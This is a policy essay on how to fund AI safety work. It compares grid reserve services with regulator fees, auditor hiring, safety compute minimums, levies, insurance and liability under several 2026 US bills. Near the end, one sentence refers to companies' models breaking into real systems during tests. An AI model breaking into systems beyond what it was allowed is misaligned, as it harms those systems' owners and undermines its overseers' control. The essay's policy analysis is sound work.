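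Tests of AI models are less conclusive than tests of restart plants. A plant's owner can show that it is able to start by starting it, but when testers fail to get dangerous help from a model, someone more skilful may succeed next month. The grid is still a good example of how to buy safety work, though buying it the same way doesn't guarantee the result.

Incident response is the safety work most like the grid's reserve capacity. If a team that costs $15 million a year were paid $1 million per incident, it would lose $13 million in a year with two incidents and make $5 million in a year with 20. Paying the team to be available avoids both the shortfall in quiet years and the profit from frequent incidents, and regular drills can show whether it is available.

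A shared team could trace attacks that involved several companies' models, warn other developers and help victims. Only a model's developer could close an account or withdraw the model from its own servers, so each developer would still need its own staff. The June executive order set up a narrower shared service, a clearinghouse through which the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure find software vulnerabilities and distribute fixes.

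Monitoring depends on data that the developer holds, often including customers' private conversations. A duty to monitor, with outside checks, therefore suits monitoring better than a contract with an outside supplier. Monitoring is also harder to measure than power. A grid operator can read a plant's output every four seconds, but an inspector who finds that a company flagged 1,000 accounts doesn't know how many it should have flagged. If inspectors secretly ran 200 suspicious accounts and the company caught 150, they could estimate that it catches about 75% of that kind of misuse. Passing warnings between companies is the part of monitoring that most needs shared funding, since much of the benefit goes to competitors.

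Making a model safe in training resembles the frequency response that power plants must provide as a condition of connecting to the grid. The developer is the only possible supplier, it already has the equipment, and the work is part of making the product. But Australia's rule could specify the exact frequency deviation at which plants must respond, and no regulator can yet write an equally precise rule for honesty. A rule could require particular precautions and evidence that they work. That would be better than no rule, but a company might comply without making its model honest.

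General safety research has no counterpart among grid services, but it may have the strongest case for outside funding. Its results can help every developer, so each may leave the others to pay for it, and many people outside the companies can do the work. Governments fund basic medical research on similar grounds. The case for funding general safety research therefore has to rest on these grounds rather than on the comparison with the grid.

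### Duties as well as payments

Even if frontier AI were like a power grid in every respect, that would not show that safety work needs separate payment. The argument's third claim is that grids use obligations or payments, so under a perfect comparison either could apply to AI. In Australia, extra spending failed, but an unpaid obligation later worked.

A duty also leaves the cost with the companies that create the risk. A developer as rich as Anthropic doesn't need public money to check its own models. If taxpayers paid for those checks, the company's products would look cheaper than they are, just as a flat charge on consumers hides the cost of protecting a grid against its largest plant.

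Paying for one service can make the whole system worse when others go unpaid. Pollitt and Anaya raise this possibility for electricity, drawing on the economic theory of second best. Suppose an AI safety fund pays generously for tests of whether models help with weapons, and nothing for research into concealed aims. Some of the few people who can do both will move to the tests. If the research was doing more good than the tests, the fund will have reduced safety even though every contract was fulfilled.

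Paying for safety work is easier to justify when a regulator can't get it done by imposing a duty. A regulator can order a developer to open its model to testers, but it can't reasonably order an independent laboratory to test the model for free, or a university to discover a better way to train models. It can make developers pay for such work, which is still an obligation on developers even though the people who do the work get paid.

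## What forms could separate funding take, and how might each fail?

Lawmakers have begun to charge AI developers for oversight, but so far these charges mostly fund regulators and auditors. General safety research or a shared response team would need a broader source of funding, such as a levy.

| Form | Who pays | Who decides | What the money buys | Check on delivery | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
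| Regulator's fee | Large developers | Lawmakers and the agency | Officials, some testing | Public accounts | The agency is too small, or depends on a few payers |
| Hired auditor | The audited developer | The developer, within legal limits | Inspections and reports | Licensing | The auditor goes easy on its client |
| Minimum share | The developer | The developer | Its own safety research | Audits, publication | Ordinary work gets a safety label |
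| Levy and fund | Developers or chip buyers | A central buyer | Research, testing, standby teams | Contracts | Firms cut their own spending |
| Compulsory insurance | Developers | Insurers | Compensation, inspections | Claims, inspections | Cover stops short of the worst losses |

### Fees for the regulator

New York has already enacted a fee. Its RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and the legislature amended in 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The amended law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers, and the department will charge them assessments to cover the office's costs. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no track record yet.

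The assessments pay for officials who write rules, read the companies' filings and pursue violations, not for safety research. Their size depends on the office's costs, not on how dangerous a company's models are. If the office cost $10 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $2 million, too little to affect how any of them behaves. The more likely problem is that a small office can't keep up with the companies it oversees.

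A federal proposal from June 2026, the discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, involved more money. It would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI systems, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. CAISI could also charge fees to large developers and to the private auditors it licenses, and could pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows.

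Congress would still have to appropriate the $100 million a year after authorising it, but the amount is ten times the most that CAISI's predecessor could receive for 2024. Even if fees covered all of it and five developers split it equally, each would owe only $20 million a year. The draft would also have overridden, for three years, state laws aimed specifically at developing AI models, which might have ended New York's assessments before they had properly begun.

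A strict rule can have little effect without enough staff to carry it out. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on one plan for regulating AI, argues that requiring CAISI to assess new models would be effective only if the agency had the people and tools to keep pace with every frontier release.

The July text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a much narrower fee. Large developers would have to register with the Commerce Department, disclose their main owners and pay enough to cover the cost of running the register. The department would need other money to license auditors, read their reports and decide whether to suspend a dangerous model, and those jobs cost far more than keeping a register.

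Representative Lori Trahan has since revised that bill, and there are now two stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before use.

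Both plans need many skilled people, but their sponsors have said more about powers than about funding. The comparison by Hashim and colleagues does not cover funding. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs promises outside checks and civil penalties in its announcement of the SAFE AI outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), but does not cover funding either.

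### Does a fee make the regulator dependent?

American drug regulation is the longest test of this worry. Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products. The fee for an application with clinical data is now more than $4 million, and fees cover most of the cost of reviewing new drugs.

In return, the companies got faster reviews. The FDA agreed to targets, such as deciding most standard applications within ten months. It negotiates new targets with the industry every five years, when Congress has to renew the law. Until 2002, the law also barred the agency from spending the fees on monitoring drugs already on sale, so that work had to compete for tax revenue while reviews of new drugs had a secure source of money.

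The deadlines may have made reviews worse. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. Even if the finding is right, it shows that reviewers make worse decisions when they hurry, not that companies can buy approval. A company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug.

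But the FDA does depend on the industry in another way, because it would lose the money for many of its reviewers if Congress let the law lapse. Everyone involved therefore has a strong reason to reach a deal that the companies will accept. An AI regulator could avoid some of this if its own law made the fee permanent, did not promise release dates in exchange, and let the regulator spend the money on monitoring after release.

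Hundreds of drug companies pay fees to the FDA, but an AI agency might have only five main payers. If one of five equal payers left the state or fell below the revenue threshold, the agency would lose a fifth of its fee income unless the other four each paid a quarter more. A reserve of public money would weaken a company's threat to leave.

### Who should hire the auditor?

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, large developers would hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own published safety plans. A developer could pay its auditor but could not make the payment depend on the findings, and neither could have a financial interest in the other.

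The biggest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" (IVO). The IVO would judge whether the safety plan itself is good enough, including for models the company uses only internally. It would report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months.

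These rules stop a company from paying for a favourable report, but they don't stop it from hiring a different auditor next year. Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from a client, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract from 10 to 50 percent. The report then costs the auditor an expected $2 million a year, even though the auditor's fee didn't depend on the result.

The bill includes some protection against this. IVOs would have to disclose their funding sources and show that they are independent of the AI industry. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be adequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Congress would also get a yearly report on whether the market for IVOs was competitive and independent.

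But the threat of losing a licence may be weak when serious failures are rare. The bill would also make licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. That immunity would make it easier to attract auditors to a risky business, but a merely careless auditor would never have to compensate victims.

Developers could instead pay into a common pool, with the regulator choosing the auditors. Pollution control offers good evidence for this approach. In 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan described a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. In the experiment, some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that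 someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

Several things changed at once in Gujarat, so the pool can't be credited with all of the improvement. A second inspector can also repeat a pollution reading much more easily than a judgment about an AI company's safety plan. Still, the FRONTIER Act could include the same arrangement at no extra cost to developers, who would pay for the audits either way.

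Governments could also assess developers themselves, without private auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that with only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues for private verifiers because nobody yet knows how much testing is enough. According to the article, a licensed industry would attract talent and investment to work that out, whereas the best independent testers now depend on whatever access they can negotiate.

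Those testers could also work for a government buyer, so the need for better tests doesn't settle who should hire the testers. The decision is becoming urgent because, according to Hashim and colleagues, a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

### A minimum share for safety

A government could instead tell developers how much of their own resources to use for safety. No money would change hands, and each developer would choose its own projects.

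In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. *How to pace the US frontier*, a later proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would eventually require developers to use at least 25 percent of their computing power for safety research and at least 70 percent for serving outside customers, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research.

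The two targets are hard to compare because one is a share of research and the other is a share of all computing power. For example, a developer might use 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Safety would then get 5 of the 55 percentage points used for research, or about 9 percent of research. Raising that to a third would take about 18 percent of the developer's total computing power, which is less than the AI Futures Project's target of 25 percent.

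#### Putting a new label on old work

The cheapest way for a developer to meet a safety quota is to relabel existing work as safety work. Suppose a developer has $10 billion of computing power and uses $500 million of it for research on concealed aims and similar problems, and $1.5 billion for making models follow instructions better. A 25 percent minimum requires $2.5 billion. The developer has to add $2 billion if the regulator counts only the first kind of work, but only $500 million if the regulator also counts the second.

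The company wouldn't be lying. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability in this way, and expects regulators to know too little about the research to separate the two reliably.

It proposes making developers publish the work instead. A company that used its safety allocation for capability research would have to publish the results and the code, so it would fund all of the research while its competitors shared the benefit. An auditor would mainly check that the company had published everything, which is much easier than deciding what each project was for. Developers could also donate the computing power to outside safety nonprofits.

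Requiring publication could also make the research less informative. A developer won't want to run safety experiments on its most advanced model if it has to reveal how that model works, so it may study an older or simpler one and learn less. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow exceptions for sensitive code and have auditors decide further requests case by case. It would start with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies effectively used all of it for capability research, and raise it to about 25 percent only once the arrangement seemed to be producing real progress on safety.

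Publication also doesn't prevent waste. A company could meet the minimum by running huge, dull experiments and publishing them all. The results would help no one, including the company, but a large batch of repetitive tests costs less than assembling a good safety team. Auditors would still have to judge the quality of the experiments or let outside researchers propose some of them.

The customers' minimum has loopholes too. A developer could sell computing power to an outside company that used it to generate training data and then sold the data back. The AI Futures Project would ban developers from buying such data or training on customers' conversations, and would give auditors extensive access to check.

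### Should customers or capability research give up the computing power?

A rule that only sets a safety minimum leaves developers to choose what to cut to meet it. Gan modelled this choice, starting from the 50, 5 and 45 percent split in the example above.

A developer with that split again takes 18 months to pass through the dangerous period, during which a regulator wants more safety research. The regulator limits how much service customers can lose and does not let any new capability arrive more than a year late.

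If the computing power comes from customers' share, they get less service in the meantime, but capability research stays on schedule. Taking it from capability research preserves customers' service but slows progress. Safety researchers then have longer to prepare for each new level of capability, although the world also spends longer exposed to the dangers of that level.

Slower progress costs customers something as well. They wait longer for better models, and longer for the computing power that capability research will no longer need once it has finished. This second cost decides Gan's result:

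- If all the freed computing power can serve customers, their share jumps from 45 to 95 percent at the end. Every month of delay then costs them a lot, so it is cheaper for them to give up some service now.
- If none of it can, perhaps because the company built it for training, their share stays at 45 percent. Delay costs them much less, so capability research should contribute too.

If customers would end up with more than 63.5 percent of the computing, taking the extra safety computing from them sacrifices less than taking it from capability research. Below that share, capability research should give up some as well.

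In Gan's main example, customers can lose up to 11.5 percent of the service they would have had over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Using the computing power this frees for early safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, the fall mentioned earlier. Also allowing cuts to capability research lowers it by less than one further percentage point. These figures come from a scenario and are not estimates of the real danger.

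#### One developer's accounts reverse the answer

The split that Gan starts with may not describe real companies. According to Anthropic's accounts, for example, at least 73 percent of its computing costs go to uses other than serving paying customers. In the model, capability research becomes the cheaper source of computing once it takes more than 64 percent, even if customers could use all the computing it frees.

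Two parts of the model explain the reversal. Research speed grows with the square root of the computing power behind it, so each extra chip adds less than the last. Cutting research's share of computing power from 50 to 45 percent slows research by about 5 percent, but cutting it from 68 to 63 percent slows it by under 4 percent. Gan values customer service in the same way. Cutting customers' share from 45 to 40 percent lowers the value of the service by about 6 percent, while cutting it from 27 to 22 percent lowers it by nearly 10 percent.

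So a developer that spends most of its computing power on research can slow down without losing much, while its customers have little to spare. But the 73 percent also includes safety research and other internal uses. If those made up more than nine points of it, capability research would be below 64 percent, and the original answer could still hold. A regulator would need better figures than company accounts before relying on either answer.

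The size of the programme also matters, because a small loss of computing power does customers little harm but each further cut hurts them more. If the regulator let customers lose 34.5 percent of their service instead of 11.5 percent, the dividing line would rise from 63.5 to 106.5 percent. No share can exceed 100 percent, so capability research should then contribute whatever happens afterwards.

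The model also shows the purpose of the AI Futures Project's second minimum, which reserves 70 percent of computing power for customers. Without it, a developer in a race would probably meet the safety minimum by taking computing power from its customers, because slowing its own research might cost it the lead. By Gan's square-root rule, cutting capability research from 50 to 5 percent of computing power would reduce its speed to about a third. The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety work would help capability research as much as another 5 percent of computing power would, which would make the speed a little under half of what it was.

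### A levy and a central buyer

A levy could pay for work that no developer has reason to do, such as general research or warnings that help everyone. The law would set the charge, and a public body or independent board would spend the proceeds on contracts and grants.

Britain has paid for work on gambling harm through a levy since April 2025. Licensed operators pay up to 1.1 percent of what they keep from customers' stakes, and the government divides the money between treatment, prevention and research. The levy replaced voluntary donations, which had let each company decide how much to give.

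#### Revenue or chips

A charge on revenue is easy to calculate from a company's accounts, but revenue is a poor guide to risk. Suppose one developer earns $10 billion from fairly safe models, while another earns $1 billion and is testing a far more dangerous model that it hasn't released. Under a 1 percent levy, the first developer would pay $100 million and the second would pay $10 million.

A charge on AI chips would reach the second company, because it needs chips even if it has no customers. Gan points out that Jones ends a paper on how much to spend on AI risk by asking whether a tax on these chips should pay for safety research. Computing power is fairly easy to detect and count, and cloud companies can often tell whether a customer is training a model or running one.

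But a chip levy would also fall on hospitals, weather forecasters and safety researchers. Exempting them would bring back the problem of deciding what each chip is for. Companies could avoid a national levy by renting chips abroad, and a levy on new chips would miss those they already own. Neither kind of levy would follow the "causer pays" principle closely unless regulators could measure how much risk each developer adds.

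#### The buyer

The central buyer would have the same power over its suppliers that a grid operator has. If it lost interest in research on concealed aims, for example, the groups formed to study that subject might have to close. Multi-year contracts would help, as would splitting the money between two or three funders that choose projects separately.

The buyer would also need expert advice, and many of the best experts work for the companies that pay the levy. They might, in good faith, favour projects that their employers would otherwise have to fund. Publishing the bids and the reasons for each award, except for details that could help an attacker, would make this bias easier to spot.

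Governments can also spend the money on unrelated things. Several American states have done this with charges they collected for emergency telephone services. A law can reserve the proceeds for safety work, but a later legislature can change it.

#### Crowding out

A levy can add less to safety spending than it raises. Suppose a 1 percent levy on an industry with $100 billion in revenue raises $1 billion, and the fund spends all of it on safety. If developers respond by cutting their own safety spending by $0.4 billion, the total rises by only $0.6 billion, and each extra dollar of safety work costs about $1.67 in levy money.

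The 40 percent reduction is invented, and the real figure would depend heavily on what the fund bought. Suppose the fund spends half of its $1 billion on making models follow instructions, where each dollar leads developers to cut their own spending by 60 cents, and half on independent tests, where each dollar leads them to cut 20 cents. Developers then cut $0.3 billion and $0.1 billion, for a total of $0.4 billion. If the fund spent everything on tests and the 20-cent rate still held, total spending would rise by $0.8 billion instead of $0.6 billion, with no increase in the size of the fund.

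The effect of crowding out also depends on who provides the money. If taxpayers provide the $1 billion and developers cut their own safety spending by $0.4 billion, developers have $0.4 billion more, which they can spend on capability research. If a levy on developers raises the $1 billion, the same cut leaves them with $0.6 billion less. The same amount of crowding out is therefore less worrying under a levy, at least for anyone who fears that outside money will speed up the race.

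A law could forbid AI companies from cutting their safety spending. The American drug-fee law places a similar condition on the government: the FDA can collect and spend the fees only if Congress keeps its own contribution above a set level. That works because a public budget is easy to read. A developer, however, could satisfy such a rule by relabeling ordinary work as safety work, as it could with a quota.

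A safer approach is for the fund to buy work that companies can't easily count as their own, such as tests by people they didn't choose. The fund could also ask developers to match its money on projects that help them commercially.

### Insurance

Compulsory insurance would raise money without anyone setting a safety budget. Each developer would buy cover for the harm its models might do to outsiders, and the insurer would charge careful companies less.

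Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident. The expected cost is $10 million a year. An insurer that adds 20% for its expenses and profit would charge $12 million a year for full cover. If a precaution costs $1 million a year and halves the risk, the premium falls by $6 million, so the developer saves $5 million a year by taking it.

Real policies have limits. If the law required only $500 million of cover, the insurer would not be liable for the other $9.5 billion. The same risk would then cost it an expected $0.5 million a year, and the premium would be $0.6 million. Halving the risk would save the developer $0.3 million, so the premium alone would not persuade it to spend $1 million on the precaution.

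Insurance also works best for risks that have already caused many accidents. Insurers would have to guess the price of covering a new kind of AI disaster, and they might well exclude it. They also pay only valid claims, so compulsory cover does little about harm that victims can't trace to a particular model.

A mutual insurer, which its members own, could deal with part of this. If five developers agreed to share every member's losses equally, a $10 billion accident at one of them would cost each of the five $2 billion, so each would want to know how careful the others were.

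The American nuclear industry has arrangements like this. Every operator must carry private insurance and also contribute if an accident at any operator's reactor costs more than that insurance covers, up to roughly $16 billion in total. After the Three Mile Island accident, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer considers the institute's ratings when it sets premiums.

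Most of the nuclear companies served separate territories, so they could let their peers inspect them without giving away much of commercial value. AI developers compete for the same customers and would have to open their most secret work to rivals, or to an inspector those rivals trusted. Five members are also very few to share a loss, especially if the same flaw turned up in several companies' models at once. The members might agree on weak standards that suited them all, so a regulator would still have to supervise the insurer.

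### Rules and liability without a fund

Many people who want stricter AI safety aren't asking for a fund. In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the leaders of the US Senate asking for binding government standards and compulsory, independent audits, but not for a levy. In the letter, published by one of the signatories, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the groups argued that voluntary transparency reaches only as far as companies allow.

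There is a good case for requiring companies to test their models at their own expense, because nobody then needs to collect the money, choose projects or worry about crowding out. Suppose five developers each need $20 million of testing a year. A levy could raise $100 million to buy it, or a rule could make each company buy its own. Each company pays the same amount either way. The levy's advantage is that someone other than the company picks the tester, but a rule could provide for that too.

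Rules can fail when the penalty for breaking them is small relative to a company's revenue. The FRONTIER Act would fine developers up to $1 million a day for each violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $180 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation would take about half a percent of it. A company might accept such a fine to launch a model earlier. The bill's other powers would be harder to ignore, because a court could order the company to comply and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

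Rules also take time to come into force. Hashim and colleagues consider delay the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act, the strictest of the three bills, because most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Enforcing rules costs money too, and a law that requires independent checks without paying for competent officials could end up like Spain's voltage rules, which power plants could break without penalty.

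The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If that had been the law in 2026, the companies whose models broke into real systems during tests could have owed damages to the systems' owners. This kind of liability gives developers a reason to look for the cheapest precaution that works, so a regulator doesn't need to know which one that is. But the details are harder to get right, and the Institute for Security and Technology complains that the plan it reviewed reduces liability to a single principle, without a standard that a court could apply.

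Liability also has the limits described earlier, and it would still give a developer little reason to fund research that made its competitors' models safer.
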